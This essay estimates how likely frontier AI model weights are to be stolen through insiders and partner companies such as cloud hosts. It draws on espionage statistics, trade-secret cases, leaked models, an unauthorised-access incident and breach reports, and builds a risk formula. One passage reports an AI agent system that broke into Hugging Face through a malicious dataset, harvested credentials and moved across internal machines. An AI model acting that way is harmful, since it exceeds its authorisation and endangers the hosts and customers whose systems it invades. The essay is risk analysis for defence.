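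Estimates from the FBI case differ by a factor of about 200, depending on how many people are counted and when the secret is assumed to have begun. Only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal, and using that number instead of 500 gives about 4,400 per million. Grimes also considered dating the secret from the laboratory's opening in 1932, which would lower the estimate to 21 per million.

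Within days, a commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the equations failed when the number of people who knew the secret changed over time. On some of the paper's curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as years passed, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*. The figure of four in a million assumes a group of constant size, so the error did not affect it.

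Another commenter, Martin Robbins, made the more damaging objection that three values, one of them more than 50 times the others, could not support a general estimate. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This is a reasonable defence of an argument that big conspiracies would fail even if their members were unusually good at keeping quiet, but it doesn't help a company estimate how discreet its employees are.

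Grimes also drew his sample entirely from secrets that were exposed, an objection the philosopher Hagen (2022) raised in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. PRISM had one leak in 180,000 person-years (30,000 people for six years). If the government had run nine other programmes of the same size and length without a leak, the rate across all ten would be one leak in 1.8 million person-years, or about 0.6 per million person-years. Grimes called his number a lower bound, and it is one as far as the headcounts are concerned. But sampling only exposed secrets makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

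Hagen also discusses a criticism by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen replies that all three still came from inside the institutions concerned. Insiders are the relevant group for model weights too, so Dentith's criticism matters little here. The leakers' motives are a bigger problem. Edward Snowden and the other two wanted to tell the public about an abuse, but model weights don't usually contain evidence of wrongdoing, and a thief would want to keep the theft secret. Four in a million is at best a rough estimate of how often employees act on conscience, which is only one reason someone might take a model.

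### The Linwei Ding case

Neither set of figures covers private companies, where people steal for more ordinary reasons. The best-documented recent case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019.

Ding took designs for the machines that train and run models, but no model weights. The designs covered the workings of Google's own AI chips and of its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. He took more than two thousand pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

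The Google employee copied the contents of internal documents into Apple's Notes app and turned the notes into PDF files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded the material to his personal account on Google's cloud service.

Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company as chief executive and telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While he was in China working on it, he got a former intern to swipe his badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be at work.

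Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads, once it learned that he had publicly presented his start-up to investors. He had downloaded the files to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before he resigned. Prosecutors said he also lied to an investigator about having them.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, that the company labelled its confidential material inconsistently, and that Ding had never used, sold or passed on any of it. The jury deliberated for three hours and on 29 January 2026 convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

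The Justice Department called former Google engineer Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage. Less than seven months later, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

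On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that he was also fined $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put the fine at $25,000. Either is possible, since the law allowed up to $250,000 on each count.

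Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

If the judge's description is fair, Ding kept copying for about a year despite being a feeble thief with no special technique. But he was copying text into a notes app, a method that would not work for a model's weights. His case is better evidence of how employees decide to steal, and how long an employer can take to find out, than of how easily employees could steal a model's weights.

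### Do company employees steal more often?

Herbig's data makes it possible to estimate how often trusted government employees steal or leak secrets, but a similar estimate is hard to make for companies. Companies seldom publish how many people have access to a given secret, and a company that catches a thief may prefer to settle quietly rather than go to trial.

The Ding case allows a crude estimate. If 160,000 people had access during the five calendar years from his hiring to his resignation, one known thief works out to 1.25 per million people per year, the same as the rate for cleared people in the 1980s. The match is a coincidence. The headcount came from defence lawyers who wanted it to sound large, and most of those people would not have known how to use a chip design. The estimate also leaves out any thefts that Google missed or handled privately, and any other case that reached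 a court. On the other hand, choosing a company because it had a thief overstates the rate for companies in general.

Employees probably steal or leak secrets more often at companies than in jobs that require a government security clearance. A government spy has to find a foreign buyer and commit a crime that everyone involved knows is serious. An engineer can legally move to a competitor, and taking files as well as expertise is a small further step. Most companies also vet new staff far less thoroughly than the government vets people for a clearance. Any estimate of how much higher the rate is at companies would be a guess.

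### Motives, and which of them grow with the prize

Herbig sorted her 209 cases by motive. The table gives the percentage of people for whom each motive was the only or main one, grouped by when they began spying.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Pleasing someone else | 7% | 9% | 10% |
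| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. Many spies had several motives. Herbig warned that sorting them by motive was subjective, because it relied on published accounts and caught spies tend to describe their own motives generously.

Money is the motive most obviously tied to a secret's value, but spying has paid badly. Of the 50 people in the latest group whose payment is known, 34 got nothing. Only four people in the whole study got a million dollars, none of them in this group. Model weights could pay better, because a copy would spare its buyer the cost of training. A buyer could offer far more than these spies received and still save money. Rates of spying from a period of poor pay may be poor predictors of how people would respond to an offer of that size.

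Model owners can partly protect against bribery by giving their own engineers high salaries and shares that a theft would put at risk. Technicians at a partner's data centre usually have no stake in the company that owns the model, so the same bribe would be more likely to tempt them.

The prospect of a new job also becomes more tempting as the secret grows more valuable. Ding used Google's designs to present himself as a chief executive. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst in Herbig's study, was thinking of retiring into a lucrative consulting career. His friend Tai Shen Kuo then told him he was starting a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would need partners. Kuo took him to Las Vegas and paid for his gambling. Bergersen believed the documents he supplied were going to Taiwan, but Kuo was working for a contact in the Chinese government.

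States will put more effort into recruiting insiders as the secrets become more valuable, whichever motive they appeal to. They can look for sympathisers or arrange for someone to befriend an insider. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old contractor at the US Pacific Command, gave classified information to a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair. The press described the affair as a honey trap, but his lawyer said it was love, and prosecutors never charged her.

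Coercion almost disappears from Herbig's data after 1979, but this is limited reassurance for AI companies and their partners, which hire from all over the world. Herbig studied American citizens, and a foreign government has limited power over most of them. It has much more power over an employee whose parents live within its reach. A state would also reserve coercion for something it badly wanted.

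Theft motivated by grievance depends much less on the value of the secret. An employee who feels cheated out of a promotion may be just as angry at a furniture company as at an AI company, although stealing a frontier model would do more damage. Leaks motivated by conscience depend on whether employees believe their company is doing wrong, and emails would usually be better evidence of that than weights.

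About 70% of the people who began spying after 1990 did so mainly for money or because of divided loyalties. A buyer or a state that wants something badly enough can exploit either motive, so the risk per person should be higher for frontier weights than for the average classified document.

### A range for the annual risk

A sensible low estimate is that one in a million trusted employees steals or leaks secrets each year. That is close to the rate at which Americans with security clearances are known to have begun spying in the 1980s, and above the rate since 1990. A much lower estimate would be plausible only if the authorities catch nearly every spy and AI companies and their partners are at least as well protected from their own staff as the US government is.

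A reasonable high estimate is 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. It includes a factor of ten for thieves who are never caught, and another factor of ten for weaker vetting, easier moves to a competitor and something more valuable to steal. Both factors are unmeasured judgements. Grimes's estimate of four in a million falls inside the range, but his FBI figure of 245 in a million falls outside it, so the true rate could be higher than 100 in a million.

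Ten in a million is the natural working figure because it is ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one, but no evidence favours it over other figures in the range. The range applies to people who could take the weights without help, whether or not they have permission. The figure should be lower for a data-centre technician, who would need accomplices. Even the high estimate, one in 10,000, is probably too low for an engineer at an owner or partner company who can copy a model alone and whom a foreign intelligence service has already picked out by name.

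## How secrets have been lost through partner companies

An annual risk of theft per employee covers thefts that one trusted person decides to commit. A company that shares a secret can also lose it in other ways. The partner's managers may decide to steal it. An employee of the partner may collect the owner's secrets to do better at work, without the managers' approval. An outsider may break in through the partner because the partner's defences are weaker. Or someone allowed to hold a copy may pass it on.

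Each of these four routes has at least one well-documented case. In the two best-known leaks of AI model weights through another organisation, a recipient passed on a copy.

### When the partner itself steals

In early 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine manufacturer Sinovel bought software from an American company, AMSC, that controls how electricity flows from a turbine to the grid. Sinovel was once AMSC's biggest customer, according to the law firm Orrick, and had contracts for more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* describes how Sinovel stole the software instead of paying for it.

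To make its own version, Sinovel needed the source code, the form in which programmers write and change a program. Two of its managers, Su Liying and Zhao Haichun, persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who headed a department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and bring the code with him. On 7 March 2011, he secretly copied it from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Sinovel compiled the code into working software and installed it in several turbines in Massachusetts. The American builders of those turbines later helped the investigators.

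After the theft, Sinovel cancelled about $800 million of business with AMSC. The American company lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

US prosecutors charged Sinovel, the managers Su and Zhao, and Karabasevic in June 2013. A jury convicted the company of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and wire fraud on 24 January 2018, nearly seven years after the download. That July the judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel had also settled with AMSC for $57.5 million and agreed to pay $850,000 to other victims. By then Su and Zhao were living in China and Karabasevic in Serbia.

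The Sinovel case is a counterexample to Max Hodak's argument that a large company would not steal from a business it deals with, because it would lose too much if caught. Sinovel's managers took that risk, but Sinovel was a customer that wanted to stop buying, so it had little to lose if the relationship ended. A cloud company, by contrast, earns money from the AI developers whose models it hosts. If it stole from one of them, it could also lose the others, along with the banks and governments that trust it with data.

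In another respect, a cloud host would find theft easier than Sinovel did. Sinovel needed an accomplice inside AMSC because the source code was on AMSC's computers. A host already has the weights on its own machines, so dishonest managers would need to recruit only their own staff. Sinovel's theft shows that a partner's management can be the thief, but one conviction is too little to estimate how often that happens.

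### When a partner's employee steals to do his job better

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, supplies some of the machines in TSMC's factories. To design the right machines years in advance, Tokyo Electron has to know what its customers are planning. Its chief executive has said it sees their technology plans for the next ten years, according to *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025). Chip-industry veterans told Mochizuki and Wu that they saw no clear reason for Tokyo Electron to risk its relationship with TSMC by stealing.

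Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit. From mid-2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for trade secrets, the Taipei Times reported. Many of the secrets concerned the 2-nanometre process, TSMC's most advanced way of making chips. He photographed and copied what they gave him.

Prosecutors said that Tokyo Electron used the material to improve its etching machines, which remove layers from a chip as it is made, so that it could win TSMC's orders for the new process.

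TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated, and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025. On 27 April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other former TSMC employees to six, three and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence. The court also ordered Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit to pay NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), two-thirds of it to TSMC.

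Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit said in May that it would not appeal the ruling (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). On 30 July, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals against the two longest sentences (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). The evidence-destruction case was still under appeal then.

The judge found that Chen's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance", according to *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, an Associated Press story carried by WOKV. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found any involvement by the organisation. Yet investigators found TSMC's secrets in the company's cloud storage, and prosecutors brought further charges over them in January 2026. A company can hold and benefit from stolen secrets without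 its managers ordering a theft.

Chen had left TSMC, so he would not have had access to its files himself. But he had friends who did, and his job gave him a reason to ask them for files. Counting only the partner's staff who have access to a secret would miss people like him. Engineers also move between AI developers and cloud companies, and many presumably stay in touch with former colleagues.

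This route probably threatens a developer's methods more than its weights. A cloud salesperson or chip engineer trying to win more of a developer's business would benefit from knowing the architecture of its next model or how many chips it planned to buy. A friend could pass that on in a few photographs. The weights would be much harder to move and of little use in a sales pitch.

### When an outsider gets in through the partner

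In October 2017 Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, told a conference in Sydney about a break-in at an aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. The firm was a subcontractor several tiers down the supply chain from Australia's Defence Department. The thief took about 30 gigabytes of data on weapons that included the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and several Australian warships.

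The thief got in around July 2016 through a flaw in the firm's help-desk website, for which a fix had been available for about a year. One person ran all of the firm's computer systems. Its servers shared an administrator password, and some services open to the internet still had default logins, such as "admin" with the password "admin". The agency learned of the break-in that November. Officials said the data was commercially sensitive but unclassified, and they did not publicly identify the thief.

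The United States and its allies have spent heavily on protecting the F-35, but that spending did not protect the data stored on this 50-person engineering firm's servers. The large cloud companies are much better protected than such a firm, and than many of the other companies that handle an AI developer's work, including contractors that test models or supply training data. But even a well-defended cloud company has its own suppliers, which may be less secure.

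Suppliers are often slow to fix security problems. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarises the telecom company's yearly study of data breaches, examined the cloud accounts of third-party organisations. Only 23% of these organisations had fully fixed accounts with missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication, which stops a thief who has only a password. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, organisations took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems.

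Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with an unusual ability to find security flaws. On the day the model was announced in April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat group gained unauthorised access to it, according to Bloomberg's reporting, which *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises. They proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

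Two suppliers unintentionally helped the group. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the job gave that member some access. The group then guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from data that hackers stole earlier from Mercor, an AI-training start-up. The contractor's login and the leaked data might each have been harmless alone.

The group obtained only query access to Mythos, not its weights. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the activity reached beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. The group had also tried other unreleased Anthropic models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the connection, although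 the group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its story. If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept using the model after Anthropic closed the connection.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, and that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely. This is a good argument about query access, but it applies less directly to weights, because far fewer organisations hold them and most people who use a model have no access to the file.

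Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess. The incident suggests that a capable intelligence service could have obtained the same query access, but there is no public evidence that one did, and reaching a model's online address does not give access to its weights.

### When recipients pass the weights on

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It did not publish the weights. Researchers had to apply for access and, if approved, agree not to use the weights commercially. About a week later, someone posted the files on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download files from one another's computers. The largest model had 65 billion weights, and the files totaled more than 200 gigabytes.

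Meta never publicly identified the source of the leak, presumably an approved applicant or someone who got the files from one. The company sent takedown requests to websites, but by then too many people had copies. Within weeks hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use.

The second leak began on 28 January 2024, when an anonymous account posted a 70-billion-weight model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of the best model from Mistral, a French company that sold that model only as a service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked miqu. He said it was an old model, built from Llama 2 so that Mistral could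 quickly start working with a few selected customers, and that the leaked copy carried a watermark. He didn't demand its removal, and jokingly suggested that the poster might credit Mistral.

The leaked Mistral files were quantised, meaning they stored each weight with less precision. Quantising can shrink a model to a quarter of its original size or less while leaving it nearly as capable. This weakens the argument that weights are safe because they are large, since a thief who can compress a model before moving it leaves defenders a much smaller transfer to notice.

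Both models are long obsolete, and neither owner guarded its weights the way leading developers say they guard theirs now. Meta required only a form and a promise from the outside researchers who received copies. Mensch said Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly". The leaks are therefore poor evidence of how often a cloud company would lose a frontier model that it is paid to protect.

These leaks are better evidence about motive, since neither leaker is known to have made any money. Some people will release a model because they believe everyone should have it, or to impress others online. Vetting that looks for debts and foreign contacts would probably miss them.

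The risk of this kind of leak is highest when a partner receives the weights and runs them in its own buildings. Its engineers may be able to copy the weights to other machines for testing, and each copy gives someone another chance to take one home. When a developer runs its own service on a cloud company's machines, the cloud company's staff ordinarily have no reason to handle the weights.

### Why the statistics do not give a risk per partner

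Court records suggest that partners are a common source of lost secrets. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Snyder, Sapoznikow and colleagues, 2010) covers 394 cases in which a US federal district court issued a written decision based on trade-secret law. The cases were drawn from a random quarter of the potentially relevant decisions from 1950 to 2007 and all of those from 2008. The accused was an employee or business partner of the secret's owner in more than 85% of the cases, and a business partner in roughly 30% to 40%.

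A follow-up study of state courts put employees and business partners together at 93%, according to the law firm Littler.

These percentages are shares of lawsuits, and an owner can sue only if it discovers the loss and knows whom to blame. That is much easier when the suspect is a former supplier than when it is an unknown hacker, and foreign intelligence services are hardly ever sued. The percentages therefore probably overstate the share of all thefts of secrets that involve employees and partners.

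The cases are also accusations, and the accused won more than half of the decisions on summary judgment, where a judge rules without a full trial. Snyder and colleagues point out that many thefts never become disputes, many disputes never reach court, and many lawsuits end without a written decision.

A later study suggests how many lawsuits drop out at that last step. Levine and Seaman (2018) searched court dockets for claims under a new federal trade-secrets law and found 486 cases in its first year, from May 2016 to May 2017, about four times the 121 decisions that Snyder and colleagues found for 2008. Some of the difference must come from growth in litigation and from the new law, which gave owners another reason to sue in federal court.

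The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly breach report examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from 2025, and found that a third party was involved in 48%. The figure was 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

The 48% figure is the share of breaches that involved a third party. It isn't the chance that a partner will cause a breach, and its rise doesn't prove that partners have become three times as dangerous in two years. To find the risk of adding a partner, you'd also need to know how many third parties companies had in total, including those not involved in any breach.

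Suppose 1,000 companies have 100 breaches between them in a year, and 48 of these involve a partner. Verizon would report 48% however many partners each company has, but the risk per partnership depends on that number. If each company has 50 partners, there are 50,000 partnerships, and the annual risk for each is just under one in 1,000. With five partners per company, it is just under one in 100.

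The growth in the percentage is just as ambiguous. Partners may have become less secure, but the percentage would also rise if companies took on more partners that were each as secure as earlier ones, or if companies got better at preventing other kinds of breach. Verizon links the increase to companies' growing reliance on outside services and software.

Third parties were involved in 68% of breaches in retail and 61% in manufacturing, but only 32% in healthcare. This doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals' suppliers are safer. Hospital staff cause many breaches themselves through mistakes such as setting up a system wrongly, which lowers the share that involves suppliers.

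"Third party" also covers more than companies that hold someone's secrets. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists three kinds of case that Verizon includes:

- A thief exploits a flaw in a supplier's software that the victim runs on its own systems.
- A thief attacks a supplier that stores the victim's data.
- A thief breaks into a supplier and uses its connection to reach the victim's network.

Only a breach at a supplier that stores the victim's data closely resembles the theft of weights from a cloud host. Access through a contractor's login, as in the Mythos case, is closer to a break-in through a supplier's connection. A flaw in purchased software can hurt a company that has never shared a secret, so an AI developer would face that risk even if it kept its weights to itself.

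Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws its cases from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and similar organisations. Nearly half of the cases involved ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, so the victim always finds out. Someone who steals weights to use them secretly has no reason to alert the victim. The 48% figure is good evidence that companies commonly lose data through outside suppliers, but it is not an estimate of the annual risk of sharing a model with Amazon or Google.

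### No known theft of frontier weights through a partner

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a current frontier model through a partner. The closest cases are the Mistral leak, which involved an older model, and the Mythos incident, which did not involve weights.

This is reassuring only if the public would be likely to hear of such a theft. Most of the losses above became known because the thief used or displayed the stolen material where others could see it.

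| What was lost | How it came to light | Would a quiet theft of weights leave the same clue? |
|---|---|---|
| AMSC's turbine code | The code was running in turbines that other people could examine | Only if the thief sold a product or service based on the model |
| TSMC's chip secrets | TSMC noticed irregularities and investigated | Only if the owner could see activity on the partner's machines, or the partner reported it |
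| Australian weapons data | Another organisation alerted the intelligence agency | Possibly, if an intelligence service was watching the thief |
| Access to Claude Mythos | The users showed it to journalists | No |
| LLaMA and Mistral weights | Someone posted the files publicly | No |

TSMC's discovery is the most encouraging of these, because the company caught people who were trying to avoid detection. But it took about two years, even though the material was leaving through TSMC's own employees. An AI developer may be able to see much less of what happens inside a cloud partner's data centre.

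Companies do not always announce the break-ins they discover. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff at the time but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. A company that discovered a theft of weights would have stronger reasons to tell the authorities, but also more to fear from publicity.

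Other companies disclose break-ins sooner. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared within days, while the company was still working out whether the attack had affected any partner's or customer's data. This quick disclosure makes it less likely that every host would hide a theft. It also shows that a host may know about a break-in well before it knows what the intruder took.

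Some indirect evidence suggests that at least a few likely buyers do not have stolen weights. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that already had the weights would have much less need to imitate a model from its answers. But this is weak evidence about governments, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model might keep it for its own use rather than risk exposure by giving it to a company.

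The record is also short. The known arrangements with large cloud companies add up to perhaps 15 partner-years, where a partner-year is one partner holding one leading developer's weights for one year. Most of these arrangements began in 2023 or later. If each partner-year carried an independent 1% risk of theft through the partner, the chance of no thefts in 15 partner-years would be 0.99^15, or 86%. At a 5% risk, it would be 46%. The risk would have to be about 18% for the chance to fall to one in 20, low enough to make a clean record surprising.

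Those figures assume that every theft becomes public. If only half did, an annual risk of 10% would fit the record as well as 5% does under that assumption. The lack of reported thefts is enough to reject the idea that large hosts lose frontier weights every few years in ways that everyone notices, but not enough to show whether a partner would lose them once in a century or once in 20 years.

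## How much each added employee and organisation raises the risk

One formula can combine the risk from trusted individuals with the risk from the companies that employ them. If the risks are independent, meaning that one theft makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − c) × ∏ⱼ (1 − qⱼ)(1 − pⱼ)^nⱼ

- pⱼ is the annual risk per person at organisation *j*.
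- nⱼ is the number of people there who could take the weights.
- qⱼ is the annual risk from the organisation as a whole, for example because its managers decide to steal or an outsider breaks in.
- c is the annual risk of a common cause, one flaw or event that exposes several holders at once.

The symbol ∏ⱼ means "multiply together for every organisation", including the owner. The formula multiplies the chances that nothing goes wrong. A person with a one in 100,000 chance of stealing the model has a 99.999% chance of not stealing it. For 75 such people, the chance that none of them steals it is 0.99999^75, or 99.925%, which leaves a 0.075% chance that at least one of them does.

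When the individual risks are small, P is roughly their sum. One more person raises P by about p, and one more organisation raises it by about q plus n times p.

### The personal part

Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed over who counts as an insider, with headcounts of 50 to 100 on one count and 2,000 to 3,000 on the other. The table combines the middle of each range with the low, working and high estimates of how often trusted employees steal. It leaves out q and c.

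| Annual risk per person | 75 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0075% | 0.25% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.075% | 2.5% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.75% | 22% |

The bottom right figure is probably far too high, because most of the 2,500 people are technicians and administrators who might need accomplices. If each of these 2,425 people poses a tenth of the risk of the other 75, the 2.5% falls to 0.32% and the 22% falls to 3.1%. The fraction of a tenth is an assumption, but some reduction is clearly right.

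Karnofsky thought that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it had authorised access. If he is right and 75 insiders have access, at most 74 outsiders do. If each person has a one in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights, sharing raises the risk from individual employees from 0.075% to no more than 0.15%. This risk less than doubles as long as a partner's employees are no more likely to steal than the owner's. If they were three times as likely, because they are easier to bribe or less loyal, it could roughly quadruple.

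*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that RAND treats cutting the number of authorised people as a priority. Halving a group of 75 would halve the part of the risk that comes from individuals, but if each person adds a one in 100,000 chance of theft a year, the annual risk would fall by less than 0.04 percentage points. Halving the number would reduce the risk far more at a company where thousands of people could copy the weights.

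### The organisational part

Nobody has measured q, the yearly chance that the weights are stolen through a given partner organisation. Assuming q is 1%, one organisation adds a 1% risk each year, and five add 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, if their risks are independent. An organisation with a 1% risk adds about as much risk as 1,000 employees with a risk of one in 100,000 each, or 100 employees with a risk of one in 10,000 each.

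q could be based on an estimate in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, where Habryka gave a 6% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would decide within a year that stealing a competitor's weights was worth the risk. If the three companies are independent and equally likely to decide this, the chance is about 2% each. If we also assume that half of such attempts succeed, q is 1%. But the 6% is one person's guess, and it covers only thefts that managers approve. Break-ins by outsiders would add to the risk.

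The other check is the public record. If thefts become public, the lack of known thefts makes an annual risk of 18% or more per partner unlikely, but it sets no lower limit on the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of known thefts may therefore mean only that those attackers have not tried, or that they have succeeded without the public finding out.

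### Low, middle and high estimates

The next table applies the full formula to an owner with 75 people who could take the weights, first alone and then with three cloud hosts. The hosts have either 60 such people in total, in line with Karnofsky's view, or 2,425, in line with Habryka's broader count. Each person poses the same annual risk, the owner has the same organisational risk as each host, and c is zero. The values of q are assumptions.

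| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk per person | One in a million | One in 100,000 | One in 10,000 |
| Annual risk per organisation | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| **Chance of a theft in a year** | | | |
| Owner alone | 0.11% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| With three hosts, 60 people | 0.41% | 4.1% | 20% |
| With three hosts, 2,425 people | 0.65% | 6.3% | 37% |

The owner's own share of the theft risk is rightly well above zero. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

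Sharing could multiply the risk even if Karnofsky is right about the headcount. In the middle case with 60 people at the hosts, sharing raises the number of people by 80% but nearly quadruples the annual chance of a theft, from 1.1% to 4.1%. Almost all of the increase in risk comes from the three additional organisations. Over five years, a 4.1% annual risk adds up to about 19%.

The 37% estimate is hard to reconcile with the record. It implies a risk of about 12% a year at each host. At that rate, if every theft became public, the chance of seeing none in 15 partner-years would be only 14%.

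The most important input depends on what ordinary staff at the hosts can do. The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time from its low value to its high value.

| People at the three hosts who could take the weights | Result when only the risk per person changes | Result when only the risk per organisation changes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.0% to 5.2% | 0.5% to 19% |
| 2,425 | 4.2% to 25% | 2.9% to 21% |

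If only a few dozen partner employees could take the weights, the organisational risk matters far more than anything else, so an owner would gain more from removing one host than from vetting all partners' staff twice as carefully. If thousands could, the risk per person matters slightly more. The smaller count seems more accurate for a host whose systems work as advertised, so the organisational risk, q, is the most important input, and it has the least evidence behind it.

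### One flaw, many holders

The multiplication assumes that each holder's security fails independently, but the holders run much of the same software. Many use the Linux operating system, Nvidia's drivers and Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to machines. A serious flaw in any of these could expose an owner and all its hosts in the same week.

If five hosts each have a 1% annual risk of theft and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 4.9%. If all of the risk comes from one shared flaw that exposes all five hosts at once, the chance is 1%. If half of each host's risk is shared, it is about 3%. Adding up the hosts' risks overstates the chance of a theft when those risks overlap. Removing a partner also reduces the chance by less when risks overlap. Going from five hosts to four lowers it from 4.9% to 3.9% if the risks are independent, but only from about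 3% to 2.5% if half of each host's risk is shared.

An owner who audits each partner separately can underestimate the total risk by missing causes of theft that the partners share. Including a shared cause with an assumed 2% annual risk would raise the middle estimate from 4.1% to 6.0%.

Some of that 2% would exist without any partners, because the owner probably runs the same software. Partners can keep the weights exposed for longer, because a thief who knows of a flaw needs only one company that has the weights and has not installed the fix. If the owner takes two days to install it and the slowest partner takes 30, the weights are exposed for 30 days instead of two.

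That example is invented, but some real hosts are slow to install security updates. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres, tested 32 computing clusters from 25 AI cloud providers (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*). The testers used only published descriptions of known flaws, some more than three years old, and often only had to check whether a provider was running outdated software.

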